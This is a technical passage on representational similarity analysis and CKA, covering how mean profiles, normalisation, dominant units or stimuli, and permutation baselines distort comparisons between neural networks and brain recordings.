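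Correlation distance has the same weakness because it subtracts each pattern's average over units, whereas centring subtracts each unit's average over stimuli. Researchers describe both operations as "removing the mean", so they need to state in the methods section which one they used.

How much the origin matters depends on the size of the mean profile. If μ is the mean profile and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of unit k over the stimuli, the average cosine between two uncentred patterns is roughly

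$$m=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

because the inner product of two different patterns averages $\|\mu\|^2$ and the squared length of a pattern averages the denominator. When m is close to 1, the patterns mostly reflect what all the stimuli have in common.

### An untrained network and the visual cortex

Several groups have reported that networks with random weights match V1 at least as well as trained networks do. This would suggest that architecture explains much of early vision without learning. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention*, traced one such result from his own earlier preprints to the treatment of the mean profile.

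The original comparison used fMRI data from three people in the THINGS collection, who each saw 720 pictures once. The networks were small convolutional networks, either untrained or trained on CIFAR-10, with five random initialisations of each. Leutenegger averaged their first-layer activations over positions, computed RDMs with correlation distance, and correlated them with the RDMs from V1. The untrained networks scored 0.030 higher than the trained ones (95 percent interval 0.018 to 0.042).

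He had z-scored each voxel, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, over all 9,840 of a participant's trials. This removed the voxel's overall mean, but each participant saw all 720 pictures in a single session. Because responses drift between sessions, that session still had its own mean profile. Removing this profile reduced the advantage to 0.005.

Leutenegger then tested the explanation on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), using 515 images that all eight participants saw three times. Researchers normally z-score these data within each session. He predicted that the untrained network would overtake the trained one without this normalisation, and recorded the prediction before downloading the unnormalised data. The table gives the untrained network's V1 score minus the trained network's, for single presentations.

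| Treatment of the voxels | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Unnormalised | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Z-scored over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Z-scored within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |
| Unnormalised, amplitude structure removed | +0.021 | −0.009 |

The prediction held in all eight participants. Z-scoring over all sessions was harmless in NSD because the presentations of the 515 images were spread over 30 sessions. Averaging the three presentations of each image reduces noise, but it increased the unnormalised advantage from 0.116 to 0.166, so cleaner data would not have exposed the problem. Centring the network was enough to prevent it. When Leutenegger z-scored the network's units, the difference in the unnormalised data fell to 0.002 in THINGS and −0.004 in NSD.

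### Why a shared profile favoured one network

The last row of the table refers to response amplitude. For image i, let $g_i$ be the cosine between its pattern and the mean profile. If the rest of each pattern is unrelated from image to image, the cosine between two patterns is $g_ig_j$, and their distance is

$$1-g_ig_j=(1-g_i)+(1-g_j)-(1-g_i)(1-g_j)$$

The final product is small when the amplitudes are near 1, so the distance is approximately $2-g_i-g_j$, the form Leutenegger used. Two images with amplitudes of 0.9 have a distance of 0.19, while two with amplitudes of 0.5 have a distance of 0.75. Images that drive the shared profile weakly are therefore far apart by this measure, even if their amplitudes are equal. In V1, the amplitude tended to rise with an image's contrast energy, a measure of how strongly its light and dark areas alternate.

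In the unnormalised NSD data, this amplitude matrix correlated with the V1 RDM at 0.88, compared with 0.07 after z-scoring within sessions. The corresponding correlation was 0.56 for the untrained network and 0.21 for the trained one. The two networks' amplitudes matched those of V1 about equally well (0.189 and 0.187). The untrained network scored higher because its RDM reflected amplitude more strongly, and V1's RDM also mostly reflected amplitude. Regressing the amplitude matrices out of the RDMs eliminated the untrained network's advantage in NSD.

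The advantage never appeared when Leutenegger used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict each voxel's responses from the network's features. A voxel's average response is a constant, which the regression's intercept absorbs. The trained network predicted V1 better in both data sets, whether he pooled the features over the whole image or kept a grid of up to 8 × 8 positions. With a 4 × 4 grid, its median correlation with the voxels was 0.043 higher in THINGS and 0.054 higher in NSD.

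Leutenegger also predicted the voxels from each image's luminance and local contrast, and this simple baseline did better than either network. In THINGS, averaging each measure over the whole image gave a median correlation of 0.081, compared with 0.064 for the trained network's 32 pooled channels. In NSD, with a 4 × 4 grid, the baseline reached 0.417, the trained network 0.395 and the untrained network 0.342. Because the baseline did better, it is hard to use V1 in these data to draw conclusions about learning.

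The mean profile can also inflate scores for models that generate brain activity. If a researcher correlates predicted and measured responses across voxels, a model that outputs the mean profile for every image will score well. Bui, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *StimFlow*, avoid this by z-scoring the voxels and computing each voxel's correlation over images. They reran a competing model this way and got a lower score than its original paper reported, where preprocessing had kept each voxel's mean. But adding a constant to a voxel's responses can't by itself change that voxel's correlation over images, so something else must have caused the drop, such as a difference in training or in how the original evaluation computed the correlation.

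### How far the evidence goes

The NSD prediction is the strongest part of Leutenegger's case, because he fixed it in advance and it held in every participant. The rest deserves more caution because the study is a single-author preprint with samples of three and eight participants, and Leutenegger wrote the rules for later analyses after seeing earlier results. Twenty-four of its 88 predictions failed. He also discloses that Claude, a language model, wrote and ran analysis code and drafted most of the text.

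The scores are low. In THINGS, the RSA scores at V1 ranged from 0.008 to 0.053, so a difference of 0.030 is large relative to the scores but small in absolute terms. In NSD, the two networks reached 10 to 15 percent of the lower estimate of the noise ceiling, the score a perfect model could reach given measurement noise.

One result in THINGS also remains unexplained. With Euclidean distance, the untrained network was ahead by 0.023 under all three treatments of the voxels. The mean profile can't account for this lead, because subtracting it doesn't change Euclidean distances. The lead was absent in NSD (−0.003), so it may be specific to the 720 pictures or three people in THINGS.

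### Reasons to keep a mean

Leutenegger recommends centring or normalising the voxels within each session. But centring has a drawback, because the new origin depends on which stimuli the researcher included. With two stimuli, centring always makes the patterns opposites. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and their cosine drops from 0 to −1.

If a researcher subtracts the average over a whole recording, the rest periods also affect the result. Suppose the two stimuli take up equal time and the response at rest is (0, 0).

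| Share of the recording spent at rest | Cosine after subtracting the average |
|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 |
| 50% | −0.60 |
| 90% | −0.10 |

The length of the pauses determines the angle between the stimuli, even though it is unrelated to how the brain represents them. Leutenegger cites 2017 simulations by Ramírez showing that demeaning can lead to "representational confusion". The practical advice conflicts with Leutenegger's only if the original zero is meaningful. An angle can be informative if it is measured from a well-estimated resting level, but it is less so if that level drifts between sessions.

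Spike counts have a natural zero. In *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) generally advise against subtracting a baseline from them, partly because the resulting negative rates violate the assumptions of methods designed for spikes. They make an exception for brain areas whose average rate drifts strongly and slowly.

A related argument concerns the regional mean, which is the average over units for one stimulus. It is a single number per stimulus, unlike the mean profile, which has one number per unit. A face-selective region, for example, responds more strongly overall to faces, but correlation distance discards this difference. Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Framed RSA*, restore it by adding two artificial patterns to the RDM, one with zeros for every unit and one with the same constant for every unit. The squared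 distance from a pattern x to the first is $\|x\|^2$, and to a constant pattern c it is

$$\|x-c\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|c\|^2-2\,x\cdot c$$

Since x · c is the constant times the sum of x, the two distances together determine the regional mean. For example, the white cat's pattern in system A is (5, 3). Its squared distance is 34 from (0, 0) and 20 from (1, 1), so x · c = (34 + 2 − 20)/2 = 8, the sum of its two activations. The added patterns also make the RDM sensitive to where the whole set of patterns lies.

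Taylor and Kriegeskorte tested whether framed RSA helps to identify a brain region in one person from the same region in others, using 14 visual regions and all eight NSD participants. Framed RSA was more accurate than standard RSA, especially for regions defined by their preference for faces or places. With many stimuli, however, the regional means alone were more accurate than either method. Framed RSA also outperformed standard RSA at matching layers between ten copies of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained from different random starts.

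These results show that average responses carry information about a region's identity, but not that a model matching those averages computes the same thing as the region. For example, amplitude in V1 does reflect contrast, but in Leutenegger's data it favoured a network that predicted amplitude no better than its rival did. Reporting the regional mean and the geometry separately would keep either from obscuring the other.

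### What voxels do to the regional mean

There is another reason to subtract the regional mean from fMRI patterns. Each voxel pools the activity of many thousands of neurons. Suppose that a voxel sums N neurons with random non-negative weights, drawn independently with mean w and variance v. If two stimuli change the neurons' activity by $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$, the expected squared difference in the voxel is

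$$v\sum_j\delta_j^2+w^2\Big(\sum_j\delta_j\Big)^2$$

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and v = w². If half the neurons' responses increase by 1 and half decrease by 1, the second term is zero and the total is 10,000v. If all of them increase by 1, the total is 10,000v + 100,000,000v, about 10,000 times as much. The Euclidean distance between the neurons' response patterns is the same in both cases. Averaging therefore exaggerates changes that all neurons share and nearly hides the rest.

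Subtracting the pattern's mean over voxels removes the exaggeration. The second term comes from a shift that is the same in every voxel on average, so it cancels. The remaining term is proportional to $\sum_j\delta_j^2$, the true squared distance between the neural patterns. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte prove this in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?* (2025). This result may explain why correlation distance, which includes the subtraction, has worked well with fMRI.

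The result requires each voxel to sample the neurons independently, but in a real brain neighbouring neurons often have similar preferences. The journal *eLife* judged the evidence solid but suggested simulating what happens when the assumptions fail. The correction doesn't apply to recordings from randomly chosen single neurons, because these don't exaggerate the shared changes. It also wouldn't have prevented Leutenegger's problem. His correlation distance already subtracted the mean over voxels, but that couldn't remove the session's profile, which varied from voxel to voxel.

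### Scaling each unit

Centring leaves differences in variance between units. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation removes them, which can change a score a lot. In the cats and vans example, this scaling turns both rectangles into the same square, and CKA rises from 0.47 to 1.

Whether scaling improves the comparison depends on where the differences in scale came from. Van den Bosch and colleagues note that different types of EEG and MEG sensor produce values that differ by orders of magnitude, so their raw scale doesn't indicate their importance. But in a trained network, Kornblith and colleagues argued, a large variance may reflect what the network has learned.

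Z-scoring the units before computing CKA also makes the result depend on the choice of axes, so it is no longer invariant to rotation. For example, rotating system A by 45 degrees gives a copy in which each unit mixes kind and colour. Before scaling, the original and the copy have a CKA of 1. Both units in the copy have the same variance, so scaling them preserves its rectangle, but scaling the original's units turns its rectangle into a square. CKA between the two is then 80/√(272 × 32), or 0.86.

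For brain recordings, van den Bosch and colleagues recommend dividing each voxel by the standard deviation of its noise. This differs from z-scoring over stimuli. Suppose one voxel has a signal variance of 9 and a noise variance of 1, and another has only noise, also with a variance of 1. Z-scoring gives both a variance of 1, so the voxel with no signal counts as much as the one with signal. Dividing by the noise standard deviation instead leaves their variances at 10 and 1.

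### Dominant units in language models

Language models show how much a few units can matter. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four early transformer models with 768 units per layer. They split the cosine between two tokens into one term per unit:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i\frac{u_iv_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, a single unit contributed at least 99 percent of the average cosine. In the final layer, one unit averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Even if that unit never varied, two otherwise unrelated tokens would have a cosine of about 0.99.

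A large constant raises all the cosines together but does not necessarily change which pairs are most similar. To test whether it does, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the units that contributed most to the cosines and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining units could explain.

| Representation | One unit removed | Three units removed |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 12 | 3% | 2% |
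| BERT, layer 11 | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 82% | 23% |
| word2vec (older word vectors) | 99.8% | 99% |

In the late layers of these models, cosine similarity thus mostly compares a few units. Euclidean distance had the same problem, because these units also have very high variance. Timkey and van Schijndel set one unit at a time to zero, measured the change in the model's predictions, and found that the units that dominated cosine similarity did not have a similarly dominant effect on the predictions. The activity of these units correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation.

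Z-scoring the units largely solved the problem. Cosine similarity then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and the later layers no longer seemed to have lost the meanings of words. Subtracting the mean alone would not have been enough, because a unit with a huge variance still dominates after centring.

The same is true of linear CKA, which always centres the units. Suppose 767 uncorrelated units have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 100. The high-variance unit accounts for 12 percent of the total variance, but CKA uses squared covariances, and that unit accounts for 10,000 of their total of 10,767, or 93 percent. *How Perturbations Propagate* therefore removes the five units with the highest variance before computing CKA. Both of its matrices come from the same model, so it can remove the same five columns from each. To compare two different models, a researcher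 would have to decide separately how many units to remove from each.

Removing units is more drastic than scaling them, but both affect the comparison. Ablating a unit that dominates the cosine similarity may change a model's predictions less than the unit's magnitude suggests, but it can still do harm. If a conclusion about two language models depends on such units, the score should be reported both with and without them.

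### Reducing dimensions and choosing a distance

Researchers often replace the units with a smaller number of principal components. This is risky with correlation distance because the sign of a component is arbitrary, yet flipping it changes the correlation between patterns. For example, the patterns (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a correlation of −1. Flipping the sign of the third component gives (1, 2, −3) and (3, 2, −1), which have a correlation of 0.91. The cosine similarity is 0.71 in both cases. Cosine or Euclidean distance is therefore safer after this step.

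The order of steps also matters, because principal components will mostly follow the units with the largest variance unless the units are scaled first.

The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance comes down to whether the length of a pattern should count. If $n_i$ is the length of pattern i and θ is the angle between two patterns, then

$$\|x_i-x_j\|^2=(n_i-n_j)^2+2n_in_j(1-\cos\theta_{ij})$$

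Cosine distance, $1-\cos\theta_{ij}$, depends only on the angle between patterns $i$ and $j$. If the researcher has already divided every pattern by its length, the squared Euclidean distance is $2(1-\cos\theta_{ij})$, so the two distances rank the pairs identically.

Leutenegger compared the lengths and the angles separately after centring the units. On angles alone, the trained version scored higher at V1 than the untrained one for all six standard image classifiers in NSD and for five of the six in THINGS. Lengths gave no consistent result. On lengths, the small untrained network seemed to do better in the first NSD participant, but this did not hold in the other seven.

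Correlation distance ignores the length of response patterns, which is a drawback when responses are weak. If two stimuli evoke no response in a region, their patterns contain only noise, and the correlation between them is close to 0. The correlation distance is then close to 1, as if the region clearly distinguished the two stimuli.

Van den Bosch and colleagues no longer treat correlation distance as the default for RSA. Citing work by Walther and colleagues from 2016, they describe squared Euclidean, Mahalanobis and cross-validated distances as standard. The squared Mahalanobis distance between patterns x and y is

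$$(x-y)\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-y)^\top$$

where Σ is the covariance of the noise between units. It gives less weight to noisy voxels and to groups of voxels whose noise is correlated. This makes the distances more reliable and brings them closer to how well a decoder could tell the stimuli apart. For spike counts, whose noise grows with the average rate, van den Bosch and colleagues suggest taking the square root of the rates first.

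### Analysing the data in every defensible way

When several settings are reasonable, a researcher can run all of them, an approach called multiverse analysis. Leutenegger combined four treatments of the network's units (raw, centred, scaled or both), three distances (correlation, cosine or Euclidean) and three treatments of the voxels. Because centring doesn't affect Euclidean distances, the 36 combinations give only 28 distinct analyses.

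| Data | Untrained network ahead | Trained network ahead | Interval includes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| NSD, z-scored within session | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| NSD, unnormalised | 1 | 10 | 17 |

In the last row, the only positive analysis is the original one, which uses raw units and correlation distance. In THINGS, the five positive analyses are that one and all four distinct Euclidean analyses.

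The counts depend on which analyses are included, so they should not be read as votes. Over all 36 combinations in THINGS, the untrained network was ahead in 13 and the trained one in 9, but this counts the Euclidean analyses three times. Counting them once reverses which network is ahead more often, and adding more variants of one distance would shift the balance again. Even the 28 distinct analyses use the same images and people, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

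The spread of results is more informative than the majority result because it shows which analysis choices change the answer. The researcher can then ask whether those choices suit the question. In NSD, the untrained network led only when voxels were unnormalised, units were uncentred and dissimilarity was measured with correlation distance. A claim that depends on such a combination needs a reason for each choice.

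The dependence also appears outside Leutenegger's small networks. For four of the six standard classifiers in THINGS, two of the four analyses he examined most closely favoured opposite versions of the same network, and both intervals excluded zero. He recommends that benchmarks fix one primary procedure and also publish the rankings under other normalisations. Choosing the primary procedure before seeing the rankings prevents researchers from picking whichever of the 28 analyses favours their preferred model.

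## Can a few stimuli or directions decide the score?

Linear CKA can depend almost entirely on a few strong directions of activity, or on a few stimuli that evoke unusually large responses. Both problems follow from the way the formula weights variance, so they can occur even with noiseless data and many stimuli.

### Why large components dominate

In the decomposition that Kang and colleagues use, CKA adds up the squared overlaps between the two systems' principal components, each weighted by the product of the two components' variances. If both systems have the same components with the same variances $\lambda_i$, the share of the score that comes from component i is

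$$w_i=\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

A component with ten times the variance of another therefore counts a hundred times as much. The participation ratio γ, which measures effective dimensionality, shows how concentrated the weights are. If a component holds a share p of the total variance, its weight is $w=p^2\gamma$. Since w can't exceed 1, γ can't exceed 1/p². If one direction holds half the variance, the effective dimensionality is at most 4, however many other directions there are.

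| Variances of 100 components | Largest component's share of variance | Its share of the CKA weight | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| Proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 19% | 61% | 16 |
| One of 99, the rest of 1 | 50% | 99% | 4 |

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, compared this weighting with that of Procrustes distance. They took a recording, replaced one principal component with noise of the same variance, and compared the result with the original. If component k is the one replaced, then

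$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \text{Bures similarity}\approx1-\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

When one component of a system is replaced with noise, the drop in score is quadratic in that component's variance for CKA and linear for Bures similarity, the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance. Scores from five sets of monkey recordings matched these predictions. If two components hold 90 and 10 percent of the variance, replacing the smaller one lowers Bures similarity to 0.90 but CKA only to 0.99. A researcher could easily take a CKA of 0.99 to mean that the original and altered systems are nearly identical, although one of the two dimensions is now noise.

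### One stimulus in a thousand

A single stimulus can have as much influence as a dominant direction. Suppose two unrelated systems, with 100 units each, respond to 1,000 stimuli with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. A typical pattern has a length of 10, and the null baseline is 100/1,101, or 0.09. Then suppose the pattern for the same stimulus shifts by a distance of 173 in both systems, though not necessarily in the same direction.

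The moved pattern's inner product with itself is now about 173² + 100, or 30,000, which contributes about 900 million to the squared norm of the Gram matrix. Its inner products with the other 999 patterns add about 60 million, and all the remaining entries add about 110 million. In the numerator of CKA, the large entry again contributes about 900 million because it is in the same cell of both matrices, and the rest of the diagonal contributes about 10 million. CKA is therefore about 910/1,070, or 0.85, although the systems have nothing in common except one stimulus that is extreme in both.

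Debiased CKA removes this effect because it leaves out the diagonal, where the large entry lies, so the expected score returns to zero. But if several stimuli move together, their inner products with one another are also large, and these lie off the diagonal. For a group of m stimuli, debiasing removes only about 1/m of the effect. In the table, all the moved stimuli in a system move in the same direction, by distances that keep the total squared displacement at 30,000.

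| Stimuli moved | Distance moved | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 173 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 122 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 55 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 17 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

In the last row, a tenth of the stimuli have moved by less than twice the length of a typical pattern. A picture category that evokes a strong response could easily produce a shift of that size.

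Other scores react differently to the single moved stimulus. RSA with Pearson correlation on squared distances rises from 0 to 0.999, because all 999 distances to that stimulus are very large in both RDMs. With Spearman correlation, RSA stays below 0.01, because those distances make up only 0.2 percent of the ranks. Bures similarity rises from 0.27 to about 0.44. Mutual kNN stays at chance, because the moved stimulus is not a nearest neighbour of any other stimulus.

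### Moving a group in one system

An extreme stimulus that appears in only one of the systems lowers CKA instead. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a representation with a copy of itself in which some of the stimuli had moved a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

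where ρ is the share of stimuli that stay in place, m is their average pattern in the original centred data, and $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all the patterns. The reason is that the displacement eventually swamps everything else, so the copy's Gram matrix records only which stimuli moved. CKA then measures how much of the original geometry lies along that one division.

If only one stimulus of typical length moves, the limit is √γ/(n − 1). With 10,000 stimuli and a participation ratio of 100, the limit is 0.001, even though the other 9,999 stimuli keep the same arrangement.

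However, the limit isn't always low. In the cats and vans example, moving the vans far from the cats gives system B a CKA of 0.24 with its original version. For system A, the CKA is 0.97, because the difference between cats and vans already dominated A. Davari and colleagues expect the limit to be small in practice, but it depends on how prominent the moved group was before the move.

Their first experiment used 20,000 points, half from one 1,000-dimensional cube and half from another whose centre was 1.1 away. When they moved the second cube in a random direction, CKA quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of 0.11. They found this surprising because the points within each cube kept their arrangement and the two cubes stayed separate. But the distinction between the cubes accounted for less than half a percent of the variance at first and 88 percent after the second cube had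 moved a distance of 50, so a low score is correct if you care about the relative sizes of distinctions.

The second experiment, which is closer to practice, used the last hidden layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It moved one class's representations in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped quickly towards 0, yet a single linear classifier could still classify both the original and the shifted representations with over 90 percent accuracy.

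### Different scores, same behaviour

In some networks, the score can change while the output stays the same. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output the same for every input, but makes the unit's variance a hundred times larger. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated units with equal variances, this lowers the CKA between the original and the altered layer to 0.20. As the factor grows, the CKA approaches 1/√100, or 0.10.

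*Contravariance Theory* argues that the choice of metric should matter little for networks that solve hard tasks with no spare units, because a linear match between adjacent layers then forces the individual units to match. But for ReLU networks, its theorems establish that match only up to a rescaling of each unit, so a few units with large scales could still dominate raw CKA. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, does discourage such uneven scaling during training.

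Davari and colleagues showed that a network's similarity scores can also be changed deliberately through training. They started from a classifier with 85.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and computed CKA between every pair of its layers. They then trained it further to keep its outputs close to the original ones while making the table of CKA scores match a target they chose. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, or make the scores form a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot. Accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. They also gave wide versions of ResNet-34 the similarity pattern of a narrow one, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

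A plot of activity in a network trained to make all its layers alike showed that the representations of a set of images from a single class had moved far away from the rest. The network was not explicitly trained to do this. These experiments used the unbiased estimator, so the result agrees with the arithmetic above, in which debiasing fails once a group moves together.

Models with similar accuracy can still give different answers for individual images, so this is weaker evidence of unchanged behaviour than the ReLU example. It also shows only what is possible. Ordinary training doesn't optimise CKA, and Davari and colleagues say the problematic changes may never arise in many applications. They advise particular caution with models whose training is unknown, such as downloaded ones.

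### Images that dominate large networks

Dominant groups of stimuli arise in ordinary training. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found that very wide or deep networks contain long runs of layers whose pairwise CKA scores are close to 1, which appear as bright blocks in a heatmap. These scores might suggest that the layers in a block do almost nothing.

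Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small set of images. Within a block, the first principal component accounted for most of the variance. CKA is then close to the squared cosine between the layers' first components and barely reflects the others. A few images had values on this component that were orders of magnitude above the median. These images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random starting weights. A solid blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, but a solid white image did not.

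Removing the most dominant 10 percent of the images before computing CKA eliminated the blocks in all three training runs examined. In one run, removing 1 percent was enough. This study also used an unbiased estimator.

A few dominant images can therefore raise similarity scores between layers of one network and lower them between two networks whose dominant images differ. This finding applies to networks that are large relative to their training data. The paper leaves open whether it extends to language models trained on very large, varied datasets.

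### What a high score can leave out

Cloos and colleagues asked what data must contain to get a high similarity score. They started with random noise of the same size as a neural recording and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score with the recording. As the score rose, they tested how well a linear decoder could read the variables of the animal's task from the artificial data.

One recording came from the frontal eye field of monkeys that judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. The cue could be decoded from the recording, but artificial data with a CKA close to 1 didn't encode it as well. The same happened when similarity was scored with linear regression without regularisation or cross-validation.

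The reason is the order in which the artificial data acquired the recording's components. The largest came first under every measure, but the smaller ones appeared at much lower scores when the researchers optimised angular Procrustes distance than when they optimised CKA. When they replaced the recording with Gaussian data of matched variances, each component appeared at nearly the same score as before, so the variances largely determined these scores. They also optimised pairs of measures together and found that, for this recording, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score but not the reverse.

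No single threshold defined a good score across measures and recordings. In another recording from the same kind of task, the artificial data encoded most of the cue at scores ranging from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For angular Procrustes (rescaled so that 1 is perfect), a score above 0.5 might be good for that recording, but the frontal eye field data required more than 0.8.

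These results show that CKA can be high even when information is missing. They don't show how often this happens in real models, because a model trained on the task has to represent the cue somehow, whereas optimised noise doesn't. Cloos and colleagues also acknowledge that the order of learning depends partly on the optimisation method.

### Do the largest directions matter most?

Kornblith and colleagues argue that large directions deserve their weight in CKA because networks learn them first and they recur across random starts. This view also has practical support, since linear CKA reliably matches each layer with its counterpart in networks that differ only in their random start, while several other measures don't.

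The large networks with dominant images provide a test of whether the largest component is essential. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever a layer's first component accounted for more than 20 percent of the variance. The blocks disappeared and accuracy did not fall. It improved slightly on CIFAR-100 and with little training data. The dominant component also differed between random starts, so in these networks it lacked the consistency that Kornblith and colleagues had cited in favour of large components.

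This counts against the general claim that variance measures importance, but a network that has a dominant component may still use it, even though another network can manage without one. The penalty may also have changed training in other ways that offset some of the harm. Smaller networks had no dominant images in the first place, so the defence may hold for them. Components with less variance can also matter, since a decoder needed several components of the frontal eye field recording to recover the cue. Experiments that delete principal components from trained networks, such as those by Ding and colleagues, also suggest that variance is a poor guide to importance.

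### Limiting the influence of extremes

The simplest check is to report the share of variance in the first component and plot the lengths of the patterns. If a few stimuli stand apart, researchers should report the score both with and without them. They should choose the rule for removing stimuli in advance, because otherwise they could pick the rule that gives the result they prefer. If different stimuli dominate in the two networks, both sets should be removed.

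Dividing each pattern by its length prevents any one stimulus from producing a huge inner product. In the Gaussian example with ten moved stimuli, this would reduce debiased CKA from 0.83 to about 0.01. With a hundred, the score would still be about 0.3, because the moved stimuli still point in one direction. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that a cosine kernel weakened the blocks but did not remove them.

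Another option is a kernel that concentrates on nearby stimuli. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel replaces the inner product with

$$k(x_i,x_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

so pairs much further apart than the bandwidth σ count for almost nothing. With a large σ it behaves like the linear kernel and offers no protection. At 0.2 times the median distance, moving a cube no longer affected the score in the experiment by Davari and colleagues, though they consider such a narrow kernel much less informative. It also needs more data. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while CKA with this narrow kernel needed 30,000.

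Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, adapt the bandwidth to each stimulus. Their method, MKA, keeps only the k nearest neighbours of stimulus i and gives neighbour j the weight

$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $r_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. The method chooses $\sigma_i$ so that every row of K has the same sum s. An outlier therefore has no more total weight than any other stimulus. After centring each row, the score for two such tables K and L is

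$$\mathrm{MKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle_F-s^2}{\sqrt{(\|K\|_F^2-s^2)(\|L\|_F^2-s^2)}}$$

Moving one of two clusters away from the other lowered CKA but left MKA high. The block pattern also disappeared from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Both results follow from MKA's design, because a measure that uses only neighbours can't reflect how far apart two groups are. The cluster test assumes that this distance shouldn't matter. But if a network learns to move two categories further apart, MKA may miss the change entirely.

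Tests on trained models are more informative. On a benchmark of six tasks, such as telling apart networks trained with different amounts of label corruption, MKA had the best average rank for vision models, but ordinary CKA was clearly best for language models. A simpler variant that applies an RBF kernel to each stimulus's nearest neighbours did about as well as MKA overall and often better. Most of the benefit in vision therefore seems to come from restricting the comparison to neighbours. The language results suggest that this restriction can also discard useful information.

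## How can a score be tested against chance?

Debiasing removes the baseline from CKA, but the correction doesn't apply to scores such as CCA or Procrustes distance. A permutation test estimates the baseline of any score from the data. It uses the same shuffling as the control for the brain recordings, which breaks the link between the systems but preserves each one's geometry.

### From shuffled scores to a calibrated score

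Gröger and colleagues turn the shuffled scores into a calibrated score in five steps.

1. Compute the score s for the correctly paired data.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, leave X alone, and recompute the score. Do this K times to get K null scores.
3. Choose a significance level α, usually 0.05, and sort s and the null scores together from lowest to highest. The critical value τ is the score in position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up.
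4. Compute the p-value, counting the real pairing as one of the K + 1 arrangements:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{null scores}\ge s\}}{K+1}$$

5. Rescale the score so that τ becomes 0 and the highest possible score, usually 1, stays where it is:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

With K = 200 and α = 0.05, τ is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores, so s exceeds τ only if it is among the ten highest. If the systems are unrelated, the real pairing's score is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of a false positive is at most 10/201, just under 5 percent.

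Suppose the observed score is 0.55 and the critical value is 0.51. The calibrated score is then 0.04/0.49, or about 0.08, so similarity that looked moderate is barely more than chance.

For the cats and vans, the 24 possible orders give CKA values of 1, 0.94, 0.47, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.06, each four times. The real pairing scores 0.47, and half the orders score at least that high, so p = 0.5. Four stimuli are too few for this test to detect anything. Even comparing system A with itself would give p = 4/24, or 0.17, because four of the orders leave its Gram matrix unchanged.

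The average CKA over all possible shuffles has an exact formula:

$$\text{average}=\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_X\gamma_Y}}{n-1}$$

where the participation ratios are those of the measured data. In the example both are 25/17, so the average is 0.49, slightly above the real score. For debiased CKA, the average over all shuffles is exactly zero.

Earlier, the measured CKA of partly similar systems was roughly B + (1 − B) times the true value, where B is the null baseline, or average null score. Solving for the true value gives the formula in step 5 with B in place of τ. Since τ is slightly above B, the calibrated score is slightly lower than this estimate. If B were 0.50 in the example above, using it instead of τ would give 0.10 rather than 0.08. This explains why calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA when Gröger and colleagues compared them on simulated data with 1,024 stimuli.

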